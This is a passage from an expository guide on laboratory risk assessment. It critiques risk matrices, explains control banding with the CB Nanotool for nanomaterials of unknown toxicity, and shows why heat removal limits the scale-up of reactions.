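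Michigan State University's *Biosafety and biosecurity manual* (2026) continues the move towards local assessment. It adds guidance on risk-based decisions and draws on ISO 35001, an international standard for managing biological risks. Under NIH's August 2026 proposal, NIH itself would instead review new agents that have no established guidance. This is a sensible exception to local control. A local committee can judge a familiar organism in its own building better than a distant agency can, but it has no such advantage with an organism that nobody knows, and a single national reviewer would at least apply the same tolerance for risk to every institution.

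## Rating risks with a matrix, and the errors this causes

After listing the hazards, a team has to decide which ones need the most protection. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid that combines a likelihood category and a severity category into one rating. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), a paper on electric aircraft safety, describes matrices as the most widespread risk management tool. A what-if table that lists a hazard as "possible; severe" already contains both entries a matrix needs.

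### The scheme in the American Chemical Society's guide

An appendix to the American Chemical Society's guide has a typical risk matrix. The user scores severity from 1 (no injuries) to 4 (life-threatening injuries from a single exposure), and the probability of a failure from 1 (rare) to 4 (almost certain). Multiplying the two scores gives a rating from 1 to 16, which falls into one of four levels. A low risk is acceptable, a medium risk is tolerable but needs corrective action, a high risk is tolerable only with strict controls and oversight, and a critical risk is intolerable.

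The society points out a flaw in its own scheme. An event that is certain to happen but harms nobody scores 4 × 1 = 4, and a rare event that could kill someone scores 1 × 4 = 4, so both are low risks. Most people, the society says, would not call a potentially lethal activity low-risk however unlikely the death. It therefore offers a weighted version with severity scores of 1, 5, 10 and 20. The table gives the original level, with the weighted level in brackets where it differs:

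| Probability of failure | No injuries | Minor injuries | Moderate injuries | Life-threatening injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (90–100%) | Low | High | Critical (High) | Critical |
| Likely (50–90%) | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
| Possible (10–50%) | Low | Low (Medium) | Medium (High) | High |
| Rare (1–10%) | Low | Low | Low (Medium) | Low (High) |

The weighting would have mattered at Texas Tech. The students trusted hexane to keep their compound from exploding, so they might well have rated an explosion as rare. With that rating, the risk is acceptable on the original scale but requires strict controls and oversight on the weighted one.

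But the weighting also lowers one rating, that of an almost certain moderate injury, from critical to high, which makes the risk tolerable instead of intolerable. The moderate category includes "life impacting" injuries. Under both versions, a failure that could kill someone is also tolerable with strict controls, even if it has up to a 50 percent chance of happening. Few laboratories would knowingly accept that risk. The society calls its scales arbitrary and tells each institution to set its own, so a laboratory should not copy the table unchanged.

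The probability scale needs revising too, because its percentages do not refer to any period or number of runs. A failure with a 1 percent chance per run has a 63 percent chance of happening at least once in 100 runs. The scale also has nothing between 1 percent and zero, which the society reserves for materials and processes that are not in the laboratory. Many serious laboratory accidents probably have less than a 1 percent chance of happening in any one run. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, each axis must span the full range of outcomes that people consider possible.

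Laboratories like matrices because they are quick and need no measurements. Institutions can also use a matrix to compare very different laboratories on one scale and decide where to send safety staff. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, report that the international standards body ISO lists ease of use and rapid ranking as strengths. ISO also warns that ratings vary between users and that users cannot add low risks together to get a medium one. This is a problem for a new experiment with many hazards. If 15 hazards each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 54 percent, even though each hazard is rated "rare".

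### Cox's conditions for a sensible matrix

The best-known critique of matrices comes from the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*. He treated risk as likelihood multiplied by severity and asked when a matrix's ratings would agree with it. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a 2009 blog post, explains his three conditions using green for the lowest rating and red for the highest:

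- Weak consistency: every hazard in a red cell has a higher risk than every hazard in a green cell.
- Betweenness: when likelihood and severity rise together, the rating cannot jump from green to red without passing through another colour.
- Consistent colouring: hazards with equal risks have the same colour.

No grid can fully meet the condition on consistent colouring. Hazards of equal risk lie along a curve, because higher severity can make up for lower likelihood, but the grid's cells have straight edges. Cox therefore requires it only for red and green.

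Even these modest conditions determine most of the colours. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, and a green cell and a red cell meet at severity 0.5, with both covering likelihoods from 0.5 to 1. A hazard in the green cell with severity 0.49 and likelihood 0.99 has a risk of about 0.49, while a hazard in the red cell with 0.51 for both has a risk of about 0.26. The green hazard is riskier, which breaks weak consistency. Red and green cells therefore cannot share an edge, and a matrix needs at least three colours.

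Cox also proved that the left column and the bottom row must be entirely green, and that the column and row next to them cannot contain red. A three-by-three matrix with three colours can therefore have only one pattern, with five green cells, three yellow cells and one red cell in the top right corner. A four-by-four matrix must have seven green cells, five yellow and four red.

Even a correctly coloured matrix cannot reliably rank most pairs of hazards. Two hazards of the same colour are tied, and the risks in yellow cells overlap with those in both green and red cells. The colours guarantee a correct ranking only when one hazard is red and the other is green. If hazards are spread evenly over the grid, that happens for 2 × 1/9 × 5/9, or 12 percent, of pairs in the three-by-three matrix and 22 percent in the four-by-four. Typical matrices can do worse, and Cox gives less than 10 percent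 as an example. A matrix may rank many other pairs correctly, but its user cannot tell which ones.

The requirement that the bottom row be green conflicts with the American Chemical Society's weighted scale, which gives a rare lethal event a high rating. Cox's proof assumes that likelihood starts at zero, so the bottom row includes events too improbable to matter, however severe. Nobody can show that a hazard of a new experiment is that improbable, so the society's more cautious scale is better for a laboratory.

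### A matrix that ranks hazards backwards

Cox found that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when the more severe hazards are also the less likely ones. Take a two-by-two matrix that splits each scale at 0.5. A hazard is low if neither its likelihood nor its severity exceeds 0.5, high if both do, and medium if only one does. Now suppose that likelihood always equals 0.75 minus severity:

| Severity | Likelihood | Risk | Rating |
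|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 | Low |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

The risk is highest where likelihood and severity are equal and falls as they move apart. All the hazards rated low are near this peak, with risks between 0.125 and about 0.141, while all those rated medium are further from it, with risks below 0.125. No hazard is rated high, because likelihood and severity add up to 0.75 and so cannot both exceed 0.5. Anyone who used this matrix to pick the riskier of a low-rated and a medium-rated hazard would be wrong every time, while a random choice would be right half the time.

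The numbers are artificial, but Vatanpour and colleagues expect the same pattern in many, if not most, of the situations where people use matrices, because safety measures have already made the most severe events rarer. In a laboratory, for example, small spills are much more frequent than explosions.

To see how much this matters in practice, Vatanpour and colleagues rated 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). Even so, no infection that the matrix rated low was actually riskier than one it rated medium. Such reversals appeared only after the researchers added four invented infections, based on a curve they had fitted to the real ones. For the real infections, the matrix's main fault was that its low category included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. This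 matrix may have held up better than the two-by-two example because it had more categories and each frequency category covered a tenfold range.

Reversals can also happen when a frequency scale stops too low. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, so the 10-pound leak gets the higher risk rating because each spill is worse. But the one-ounce leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

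In *Designing risk matrices to avoid risk ranking reversal errors*, Baybutt (2016) considers ranking reversals one of the most significant flaws of matrices in process safety. But a ranking is only reversed if likelihood times severity is the right measure of risk. That measure works for fuel spills, because small spills add up to a large one, but it works less well for injuries, because no number of small splashes on a glove adds up to a lost hand. A laboratory may therefore have good reason to rank a rare explosion first, even if its likelihood times severity is smaller.

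### Tests of how people read and build matrices

Cox's analysis is mathematical and assumes that people read the matrix correctly. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments that tested that assumption with members of the British public. Participants saw one or two imaginary flood risks and answered 18 comparison questions, such as which of two measures had reduced a likelihood more. Each step up the likelihood scale meant a fivefold increase.

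In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw either one of three matrix designs or a short paragraph of text. Those with a standard matrix got 7.6 questions right on average, and those with the text got 7.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those with a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right averaged 7.8, slightly better than those with the text.

In the second experiment, with 1,273 people, the researchers also changed the numbers on the axes. People who saw the usual labels of 1 to 5 averaged 7.6, while those who saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 averaged 10.4, because these labels showed how much bigger each step was. The gain remained when the researchers left out questions that people could answer by reading the new labels directly.

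*Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet by Sutherland and Protopopescu from the same project, promotes a redesigned matrix on which people got about 11 questions right. The matrix combines the new labels with larger cells and puts the explanations on the axes. But in the experiment, a group that read plain text with the new labels and a separate key scored almost the same, 10.9. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the numbers, which a laboratory can use without drawing a grid.

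The participants were mostly unfamiliar with matrices and had no more than two risks to compare. Researchers might do better after training, and a grid might help more with 20 hazards than with two. Still, the American Chemical Society's probability scores have the same weakness as the labels that people misread. A step from 1 to 2 can mean that the chance of a failure rises from 1 percent to 50 percent, even though it looks like a doubling.

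Colour may cause a separate problem. According to Sutherland and Protopopescu, people preferred measures that moved a risk into a different colour, and those who were best with numbers were the most likely to have this preference. They advise against using colour when the aim is to inform people, but the evidence is weaker than this advice suggests. Proto, Recchia and colleagues (2023), quoted in the blog post *Color and Risk Evaluation*, called their findings preliminary because the effect did not appear consistently in further analyses.

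Specialists make mistakes when they build matrices, too. In a 2013 conference paper, later summarised by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel reviewed how petroleum engineers use them. They found 527 papers that mentioned risk matrices and kept the 30 published since 2000 that recommended matrices as good practice and showed a distinct example. Most of these examples were coloured inconsistently, with some red cells representing less risk than some yellow ones.

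Five of the 30 papers used 1 as the worst score on their scales, and the rest used 1 as the best. This choice can change which hazard ranks as worst. Suppose one hazard has the highest likelihood and the lowest severity on five-point scales, and another is in the middle of both. If 5 is the worst score, the products are 5 × 1 = 5 and 3 × 3 = 9, so the second hazard ranks as worse. If 1 is the worst score, the products are 1 × 5 = 5 and 3 × 3 = 9, but a lower product now means a higher risk, so the first hazard ranks as worse. Small changes to the boundaries between categories could also reorder the hazards.

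Thomas and his co-authors found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, and Cox had found little research on the question five years earlier. The popularity of matrices is not evidence that they work, although the lack of studies does not prove that they are harmful.

Even with a well-designed matrix, a hazard's rating depends on who does the rating. In *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) found that when different people assessed public leisure activities, they could give the same hazard vastly different ratings. The ratings stayed widely scattered even after the assessors had spent a long time reflecting and learning. The hazards of an untested reaction are probably harder to rate than those of a leisure activity that many people have already done.

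### Estimating likelihood without any data

A first-time experiment has no record, so its likelihood score is a guess. By contrast, a leisure centre can count its accidents, and the Canadian researchers had ten years of data on blood donors. In *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, Wall (2011) argues that a matrix relies on experts' estimates, which have well-known biases, and does not supply the missing information. He is answering people who often defend matrices as the only option when data are "scarce or nonexistent".

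Wall lists three of these biases. People judge an event by how closely it resembles a familiar case, by how easily they can remember an example, and by whatever number they heard first. A chemist who has never seen a flask explode may therefore rate an explosion as rare mainly because they can't remember one. According to Wall, people also tend to treat probabilities below about 5 percent as zero. Nearly half of the American Chemical Society's "rare" category lies below that point.

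A few successful runs are much weaker evidence of safety than they seem. A procedure that fails 10 percent of the time still has a 12 percent chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. It takes 29 runs without a failure to bring that chance below 5 percent, and ruling out a 1 percent failure rate to the same standard takes 299. The runs also have to be alike, and researchers usually change something long before they reach 299. The Texas Tech student who reportedly said things were "just fine" after several larger batches had too little evidence to tell whether an explosion should be rated "rare" or "possible".

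Severity is usually easier to estimate than likelihood before the first run. A chemist can calculate how hot a reaction could get, or limit the damage from an explosion by making only a few milligrams. Severity estimates can also be wrong, particularly for an unidentified by-product, but the chemist can check them against the properties of similar compounds. A matrix multiplies severity by the less reliable estimate of likelihood, and the score does not show how uncertain either estimate is.

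### Better matrices and other ways to rate a hazard

Defenders of matrices mostly accept these criticisms but argue for using the tool differently. The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) says that matrices keep a workshop on track and encourage robust discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. Vatanpour and colleagues also want to keep matrices, as long as the ratings inform decisions and do not replace them. This defence is reasonable when the people who rate the risks also choose the controls. It is weaker when they send a finished matrix to a manager, who sees the colours but did not hear the discussion.

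As in a biosafety review, the discussion works better if members first write down their ratings privately. Averaging one person's "rare" with another's "likely" would hide the disagreement they need to talk about.

A laboratory can also improve its scales by stating whether a likelihood refers to one run or one year, adding categories below 1 percent, and using labels that show the true size of each step. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, propose a way for weather forecasters to issue warnings using probability forecasts of how severe a hazard will be, and then to evaluate the warnings. Forecasters can do this because storms recur, but a researcher who runs an experiment once has no such forecast to start from and too few results to test one.

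Krisper lists 24 problems with matrices and would replace them with ranges and probability distributions. An expert gives a plausible range for each factor, and a computer then draws many combinations from those ranges and calculates how often the loss would exceed a given size. Wall similarly wants experts to help model what causes the harm rather than guess the final probability. These methods suit a large project with some data. For a new reaction, the shape of each distribution would be another guess, and Krisper concedes that numerical methods have just as much trouble with factors that nobody thought to include.

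A team can still use ranges without the computer. Suppose it believes that the chance of a lethal failure is between 1 and 50 percent. On the American Chemical Society's original scale, the rating could be anything from low to high. Recording both ends shows readers that the team is uncertain, which a single "medium" would hide. The team needs a better estimate only if it would choose different controls at each end, and in that case it knows which question to test first.

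Another option is to rate each hazard by its worst credible outcome. The UK's National Risk Register does something similar by estimating the likelihood and impact of a "reasonable worst-case" scenario for each risk. Rating hazards this way prevents a team from rating a pressurised flask by its most common failure, a leak, and overlooking the possibility of a burst. But people can disagree about what is credible, and a cautious team may give every unfamiliar hazard the top rating, so the ratings no longer help it set priorities.

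The simplest alternative is to rank hazards by severity alone. The limits on batch size that followed the Texas Tech explosion work this way. This method removes the likelihood estimate, which is the least reliable number in the assessment. But it can waste effort, because a meteorite strike would rank alongside a runaway reaction. The team still needs to exclude events that no plausible mechanism could cause.

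For a first experiment, the team should consider severity before likelihood. They should control any hazard that could kill or permanently injure someone, however unlikely it seems, and choose controls that still protect people if the likelihood estimate is wrong. For the remaining hazards, a likelihood range and even a matrix can help, because a wrong rating will do less harm.

These ratings don't determine which control to apply first. Cox points out that the categories alone aren't enough to allocate resources well, because the best choice also depends on what each control costs and how much risk it removes. Halving a batch takes a minute and may reduce several hazards at once, so it makes sense to do that before spending a week on the highest-rated hazard.

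## Choosing protection when a material's toxicity is unknown

A team that puts severity first has to know how badly a hazard could hurt someone, but for a newly made powder this may be unknown. Safety specialists usually protect people from airborne substances by measuring the concentration in the air a worker breathes and adding controls until it is below an exposure limit. They can't do this for a new material, because nobody can set a limit without toxicity data.

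Paik, Zalk and Swuste (2008), in *Application of a pilot control banding tool for risk level assessment*, list four requirements of the usual method: the sample must match what the worker breathes, and the specialist must know which property of the particles to measure, have an instrument that measures it, and know the level at which harm begins. For engineered nanoparticles, which are less than 100 nanometres (nm) across in at least two dimensions, specialists could meet only the first requirement. Scientists had not agreed whether to measure the particles' mass, number or surface area, common instruments counted particles up to 1,000 nm across, and there were almost no studies of people.

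In control banding, the user puts the material in a rough hazard category and the task in a rough exposure category, then looks up the controls for that combination. This method does not require measurements of toxicity or exposure.

### Origins in the drug industry

According to Eastlake, Zumwalde and Geraci's *Can Control Banding be Useful for the Safe Handling of Nanomaterials?*, chemical companies first grouped hazards into bands to prepare for disasters such as explosions at large plants. Drug companies then adapted the idea to protect staff from biologically active compounds with little or no toxicity data. They used five hazard categories, each with its own equipment and working procedures. A company that constantly makes new chemicals can't develop an exposure limit for each one, and most of them never go on sale.

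In 1999, the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, turned the approach into a public scheme called COSHH Essentials, named after the rules on the Control of Substances Hazardous to Health. It offers practical advice to small businesses and has four kinds of control: general ventilation, engineering controls such as local exhaust, containment, and specialist advice. Schemes like this often rely on suppliers' standard warning phrases for a chemical, and a new material has none.

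### How the CB Nanotool works

Paik and Zalk of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and Swuste of Delft University of Technology developed the CB Nanotool, a spreadsheet for small-scale research with nanomaterials. The user scores severity and the probability that particles will reach someone, each out of 100.

| Factor | Maximum points | What earns the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| **Severity: the nanomaterial (70)** | | |
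| Surface reactivity | 10 | High |
| Particle shape | 10 | Tubes or fibres |
| Particle diameter | 10 | 1–10 nm |
| Solubility | 10 | Insoluble |
| Cancer, reproductive harm, mutations, skin hazard | 7.5 each | Yes |
| **Severity: the parent material (30)** | | |
| Exposure limit | 10 | 10 micrograms per cubic metre or less |
| Cancer, reproductive harm, mutations, skin hazard | 5 each | Yes |
| **Probability (100)** | | |
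| Dustiness or mistiness | 30 | High |
| Amount used in one operation | 25 | More than 100 milligrams |
| Number of people exposed | 15 | More than 15 |
| Frequency | 15 | Daily |
| Duration | 15 | More than 4 hours |

The parent material, which is the same substance in its ordinary form, counts for less because particles this small often behave very differently from it. The diameter scores reflect how likely particles are to settle in the airways, which is over 80 percent for the smallest and about 20 percent for those above 40 nm.

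The two scores then determine a risk level from 1 to 4:

| Severity score | Probability 0–25 | 26–50 | 51–75 | 76–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (76–100) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| High (51–75) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Medium (26–50) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Low (0–25) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Level 1 requires general ventilation, level 2 a fume hood or local exhaust, and level 3 containment, such as a glove box. At level 4, the laboratory needs a specialist to choose the controls. If the work creates no dust or mist, the probability falls in the lowest band regardless of the total probability score.

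The grid has the usual weaknesses of a risk matrix, but a team can count or measure most of the probability factors before the first run instead of guessing how often an untested procedure will fail.

In one of the first operations that Paik and colleagues scored, researchers weighed ceramic nanoparticles in a fume hood, milled them with a solvent, and pressed and heated the result. The particles were compact (0 points), 1–10 nm across (10) and insoluble (10). Nobody knew their surface reactivity (7.5), an exposure limit for the parent material (7.5), or whether the particles caused any of the four listed health effects (22.5 in total). The parent material caused none of those effects (0). The total severity score was 57.5, which is high.

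The group used up to 60 grams a day (25 points) of very dusty powder (30), once a week (10), for one to four hours (10), with at most five people (0). These points add up to a probability score of 75, which put the operation at level 3. It therefore needed containment, and the fume hood was not enough.

### Why an unknown scores 75 percent

Nearly two-thirds of the severity score for the ceramic particles came from unknown factors. The result therefore depends heavily on the rule that an unknown factor gets 75 percent of its maximum score.

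If a user knows only that the work involves nanoparticles, severity and probability both score 75, and the result is level 3, containment. If one severity factor worth 10 points turns out to be high, its score rises from 7.5 to 10 and the severity total rises to 77.5. Severity is then very high, and the result is level 4. A factor worth only 5 points would raise the total to 76.25, which also gives level 4.

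The developers considered scoring every unknown as high, but decided that this was too conservative and would probably burden the people managing the work unnecessarily. Zalk and Paik (2009), in *Control Banding and Nanotechnology Synergist*, add that almost everything would then have needed the highest level of control. The developers wanted to protect workers without stifling research.

Zalk, Chase and Paik (2018), in *Working With Engineered Nanomaterials; Practical Experience from LLNL*, also support the rule because it encourages people to look for the missing facts. More information tends to lower the score. They justify the 75 percent figure because it leads to containment when everything is unknown and to a specialist after one high rating. The figure is therefore a policy choice, not an estimate of how many untested materials are toxic.

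For a yes-or-no factor, 75 percent is the average score if three out of four untested materials are harmful. If fewer are, testing will lower scores on average, as the developers expect. But a group that starts with no information has little incentive to test. If the first test gives a high rating, the group moves up to level 4. If it gives a low one, severity falls to 67.5 at best, which is in the same band. The group needs favourable results on at least four severity factors to change band. Particle size and shape are a good place to start, since a laboratory can measure them without a toxicity study.

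The choice of default matters less in practice than these extreme cases suggest. The table gives the published scores for the first five operations, then the level each would have reached if every unknown had counted as high:

| Operation | Severity | Probability | Level | Control in use | Level if unknowns count as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making metal foams | 65 | 75 | 3 | Glove box | 3 |
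| Making ceramic particles in a flame | 45 | 75 | 2 | Fume hood | 3 |
| Growing carbon nanotubes | 60 | 55, but no dust | 2 | Enclosed furnace | 2 |
| Pressing and heating ceramic particles | 57.5 | 75 | 3 | Fume hood | 3 |
| Drying uranium dioxide | 66.25 | 65 | 3 | Sealed chamber | 4 |

Only two of the five levels change. The metal foams stay at level 3 by the narrowest margin, with a severity of exactly 75.

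### How other tools treat missing data

Two control banding tools, one from the French agency ANSES and one from the standards body ISO, assign the highest hazard band when data are missing. In *Control Banding Tools for Engineered Nanoparticles*, Dunn, Eastlake and colleagues applied these and six other tools to six nanomaterials, assuming each time that a few workers handled about 50 grams of dry powder a day. The ANSES and ISO tools gave all six materials the strictest of their five control levels, full containment with expert review. The CB Nanotool put carbon nanotubes at level 4, silica at level 2 and the other four materials at level 3.

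The GoodNanoGuide, a simpler tool, put silver, silica, graphene and nanocellulose in its highest hazard group because too little was known about them. It put titanium dioxide and carbon nanotubes in a lower group because researchers had studied them, even though the International Agency for Research on Cancer classes titanium dioxide as possibly carcinogenic and carbon nanotubes inflame the lungs of rats and mice. A laboratory that followed this ranking might protect people less from materials known to be dangerous than from materials whose toxicity is unknown.

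The CB Nanotool has a different weakness. It adds all the factors together, so favourable answers can offset a serious one. Titanium dioxide's cancer classification alone puts it in the highest hazard band of four of the other tools, but not of the CB Nanotool. Dunn and colleagues could not say which approach was better without fuller data on the materials.

In an extreme case, the score can hide a finding as serious as cancer. Suppose an insoluble nanomaterial and its parent material both cause cancer, and every other answer is as favourable as the 2008 scale allows. The nanomaterial gets 10 points for being insoluble, 7.5 for causing cancer, 5 because its parent does, and 2.5 for the parent's exposure limit. The total of 25 counts as low severity, so the tool requires only general ventilation unless exposure is in the top band. Paik and colleagues tell users to check the result with expert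 judgement, and any expert should reject this one, but a user who looked only at the severity level would not know that anything was wrong.

Dustiness is another weak point. It carries more points than any other probability factor, and changing the rating from high to low removes 22.5 points, almost the width of a band. But most of the eight tools do not explain how to tell high dustiness from low, and researchers have published few dustiness measurements.

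### The American Chemical Society's safety levels

The American Chemical Society calls its four chemical safety levels a form of control banding. Its guide has two tables for choosing a level, and they can indicate different levels for a new compound.

One table, which uses data on individual chemicals, puts unknown acute toxicity at level 3, the same level as chemicals whose exposure limit is below 10 parts per million. Level 3 requires a fume hood or similar local ventilation, training in the process, outside audits, and an emergency plan for the people in the room. The other table, which the guide's task force prefers, puts "novel hazards" at level 4, alongside the most severe known hazards. At that level, people may enter only with experienced staff, a supervisor reviews the written procedures, and the laboratory inspects itself every day.

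A compound that nobody has made fits both descriptions. Level 3 may be enough if the chemistry is familiar and only the compound's toxicity is unknown. If the reaction is also new, the higher level is safer.

In the data table, the level 1 entry for chronic toxicity is "None known". An untested compound fits that description, so it could get the lowest rating for long-term harm and level 3 for short-term harm. A laboratory can avoid underrating the hazard by using the highest rating in any column and distinguishing "not tested" from "tested and found harmless".

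The society says control banding gives a quick overview where typical processes are well established and is powerful when safety information is missing. Non-routine work still needs the closer assessment the society calls for, because banding can help a team choose ventilation for a powder of unknown toxicity but can't show whether the powder might explode. The CB Nanotool also covers only health effects.

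### Evidence that the recommended controls work

The first check on the CB Nanotool compared its recommendations with the controls specialists had already chosen for the first five operations. The existing controls matched the recommendation in three operations, were stricter in one, and fell short in one. Paik and colleagues saw this as some validation of the tool, but it is weak support because the specialists did not have the missing toxicity data either.

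A systematic review by Eastlake and colleagues found 235 records, but only two studies had applied control banding to real work with nanomaterials, and both used the CB Nanotool. Across 32 activities, the tool's recommendations matched the existing controls in 19, were more protective in nine and less protective in four. Where they differed from the specialists' judgments, they were usually more cautious. The review concluded that evidence was still insufficient to show that control banding protects people adequately in all workplaces.

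Air measurements are a stronger test. *A Quantitative Validation of the Control Banding Nanotool*, published in 2019, covered 28 activities at two research institutions. In every case, the recommended controls were enough to keep exposure within established limits or background levels. Comparing exposure with background levels is useful for materials that have no established limit, because if the air near a worker contains no more particles than usual, the worker is inhaling very little of the material, however toxic it is.

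The abstract calls this an independent validation, but all three authors worked at Livermore, where the tool was developed. Livermore had also made the tool's recommendations compulsory for its own nanomaterial work.

The measurements suggest that the tool is sometimes stricter than necessary. When Livermore staff weighed carbon nanotubes and mixed them into liquid, the tool gave level 3. Air samples from inside the fume hood, elsewhere in the room and near the worker's face contained no detectable elemental carbon. Zalk and colleagues concluded that general ventilation would have been adequate, but still recommended a fume hood because both the hazard and the measurement method were uncertain. In another activity, they found far more particles inside the hood than outside it, so the hood was clearly necessary.

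In *A comparison of control banding tools for nanomaterials*, Jiménez, Varet and colleagues (2016) tested four tools, including the CB Nanotool. The tools' hazard and exposure ratings differed from one another and from experimental data, so two laboratories with the same powder could choose different protection because they use different tools. The researchers considered the tools useful for identifying priorities but advised care in interpreting the results.

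Gao, Zou and colleagues (2019) had more encouraging results when they compared eight tools in *Qualitative and quantitative differences between common control banding tools for nanomaterials*. The exposure scores of three tools, including the CB Nanotool, correlated well with measurements, but they had measurements for only seven scenarios.

The largest test is OECD's *Evaluation of Tools and Models for Assessing Occupational and Consumer Exposure* (2021). It tested ISO's decision tree under the name "CB nanotool" but did not include the similarly named CB Nanotool. To pass, a tool had to rank exposures in roughly the right order, with a correlation above 0.6, and underestimate no more than 10 percent of them. Eight nanomaterial tools passed, but none of the five general chemical tools fully met the requirements. ISO's tool had a correlation of 0.63 with the number of particles in the air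 but only 0.1 with their mass.

The OECD criteria limited underestimates but not overestimates, so a tool could pass with inaccurate estimates. BIORIMA passed even though it overestimated the dust in one powder-handling case by a factor of more than a billion. The criteria protect workers, but a tool that overestimates this much is little help in deciding which of several experiments needs the only glove box.

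More recently, *The Nano Exposure Quantifier* (Vermoolen, Franken and colleagues, 2025) described a model, developed from 128 measurements, that predicts how many particles will be in the air and gives a margin of error. Its two versions had correlations of 0.57 and 0.62 with the measurements, and the researchers still planned further validation. Even a perfect exposure estimate would not show how much of an untested material is harmful, so control banding is still useful. In February 2026, ISO published a second edition of its control banding specification, for use even when knowledge of toxicity is limited or lacking.

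None of these studies followed workers to see whether they became ill. They support the claim that the CB Nanotool's controls keep particles out of the air people breathe, at least in the research laboratories that tested it, but they don't show that the hazard scores are right.

### Worst case or discount?

The main argument for treating every unknown as the worst case is that too little protection can do more harm than too much. Containing a material that turns out to be harmless wastes some time and money, but without containment, people may inhale a carcinogen for years. The extra caution takes little time or money for a single experiment in a laboratory that already has a glove box.

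The argument is weaker for a laboratory that makes new materials every week, because if they all received the top rating, the laboratory could not tell from the ratings which one most needs the glove box or the specialist's time. The US rule on unidentified by-products requires laboratories only to treat them as hazardous, not as the most hazardous substances known. A discounted score preserves some distinction between materials, and the air measurements so far suggest that it leads to adequate controls.

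To make the discount safer, any evidence that a material may cause cancer, reproductive harm or another irreversible injury should require at least containment, whatever the total score. Evidence from the parent material or a close chemical relative counts. This rule stops favourable answers from cancelling out a serious one, while materials with no such warning can keep their discounted scores.

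A team can also make the choice of default less important by reducing exposure, which it can control before it knows anything about toxicity. Suppose two people handle 5 milligrams of a slightly dusty powder once, for 20 minutes. The probability score is 13.75, with 6.25 for the amount and 7.5 for the dust. If every severity factor is unknown, the discounted score gives level 2 (a fume hood) and worst-case scoring gives level 3 (a glove box). If the same two people handled 200 milligrams of a very dusty powder for five hours every day, both rules would give level 4.

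## Starting small and setting stop points in advance

A small first run limits most kinds of harm. A tenth of the material can release only a tenth of the energy or gas, and handling only a few milligrams of a powder of unknown toxicity lowers exposure to it. The run also lets the team measure what it would otherwise have to guess, such as how fast the reaction produces heat and how long it takes to settle down.

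Scale-up means repeating an experiment with more material, energy or computing power. A safe small run does not prove that a larger one will be safe, because some dangers grow faster than the quantity does. The National Research Council points out that suppliers write safety data sheets for the largest scale at which anyone might use the material, so a chemist can't tell from the sheet how much material makes a precaution necessary. The team therefore needs to scale up in steps and set stop points before the experiment begins. A stop point is a condition that halts work until someone with authority allows it to continue.

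### Why a larger batch gets hotter

A reaction produces heat throughout the liquid but loses it through the surface. If a chemist makes 100 times as much in a flask of the same shape, each dimension grows by a factor of about 4.6 (the cube root of 100), and the surface area grows by the square of that, or about 21.5. Each millilitre then has only about a fifth as much surface through which to lose its heat.

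The liquid warms until it loses heat as fast as it produces it. Heat flows through the wall roughly in proportion to the temperature difference between the liquid and the cooling bath. If each millilitre kept producing heat at the same rate, that difference would be 4.6 times as large in the bigger flask. But warmer liquid reacts faster and so produces more heat. With the rule of thumb that the rate doubles every 10 °C, the steady difference D is the solution to:

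D = r × s × 2^(D/10)

Here r is what the temperature difference in the small flask would be if warming did not speed up the reaction, and s is how many times longer each dimension has become. The table shows an invented case in which r is 2 °C.

| Amount, compared with the first run | s | Liquid is warmer than the bath by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 °C |
| 10 | 2.15 | 7 °C |
| 18 | 2.62 | 12 °C |
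| 100 | 4.64 | No steady temperature |

The equation has no solution above about 19 times the first amount. At any temperature, the reaction then produces heat faster than the walls can remove it, so it runs away until the reactants are used up, the solvent boils or something decomposes. The first run showed no sign of this, and even the tenfold run was only 7 °C warmer than its bath, but doubling the tenfold batch would be enough to cause a runaway.

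The equation assumes that the liquid is well stirred, that each square centimetre of wall cools equally well and that the reactants last. A reaction that uses them up quickly may never run away. The equation shows how suddenly control can be lost, but a laboratory should not use it to calculate a safe batch size.

Gas causes a similar problem. A hundred times as much gas has to leave through a neck with only 21.5 times the area, so it must flow 4.6 times as fast or pressure will build up. Large batches also take longer to mix, which gives a reagent more time to collect in one place. The product may also change, as it seems to have done in the large Texas Tech batch, which had lumps.

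A chemist can compensate by adding the reagent more slowly. At 100 times the amount, an addition that took 30 minutes would need about 2 hours 20 minutes to keep the liquid at the same temperature. This works only if the reagent reacts as soon as it is added. Slower addition also keeps the mixture warm for longer, so an unstable product has more time to decompose.

### Using calorimetry to choose the next step

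Before increasing the amount, the team needs to know how hot the mixture could get if the cooling failed, and what would happen at that temperature. The team can use a reaction calorimeter to estimate the temperature, because it measures both how much heat the reaction releases and how quickly the heat comes out as the reagent goes in. They can then use an accelerating rate calorimeter to find out what would happen at that temperature.

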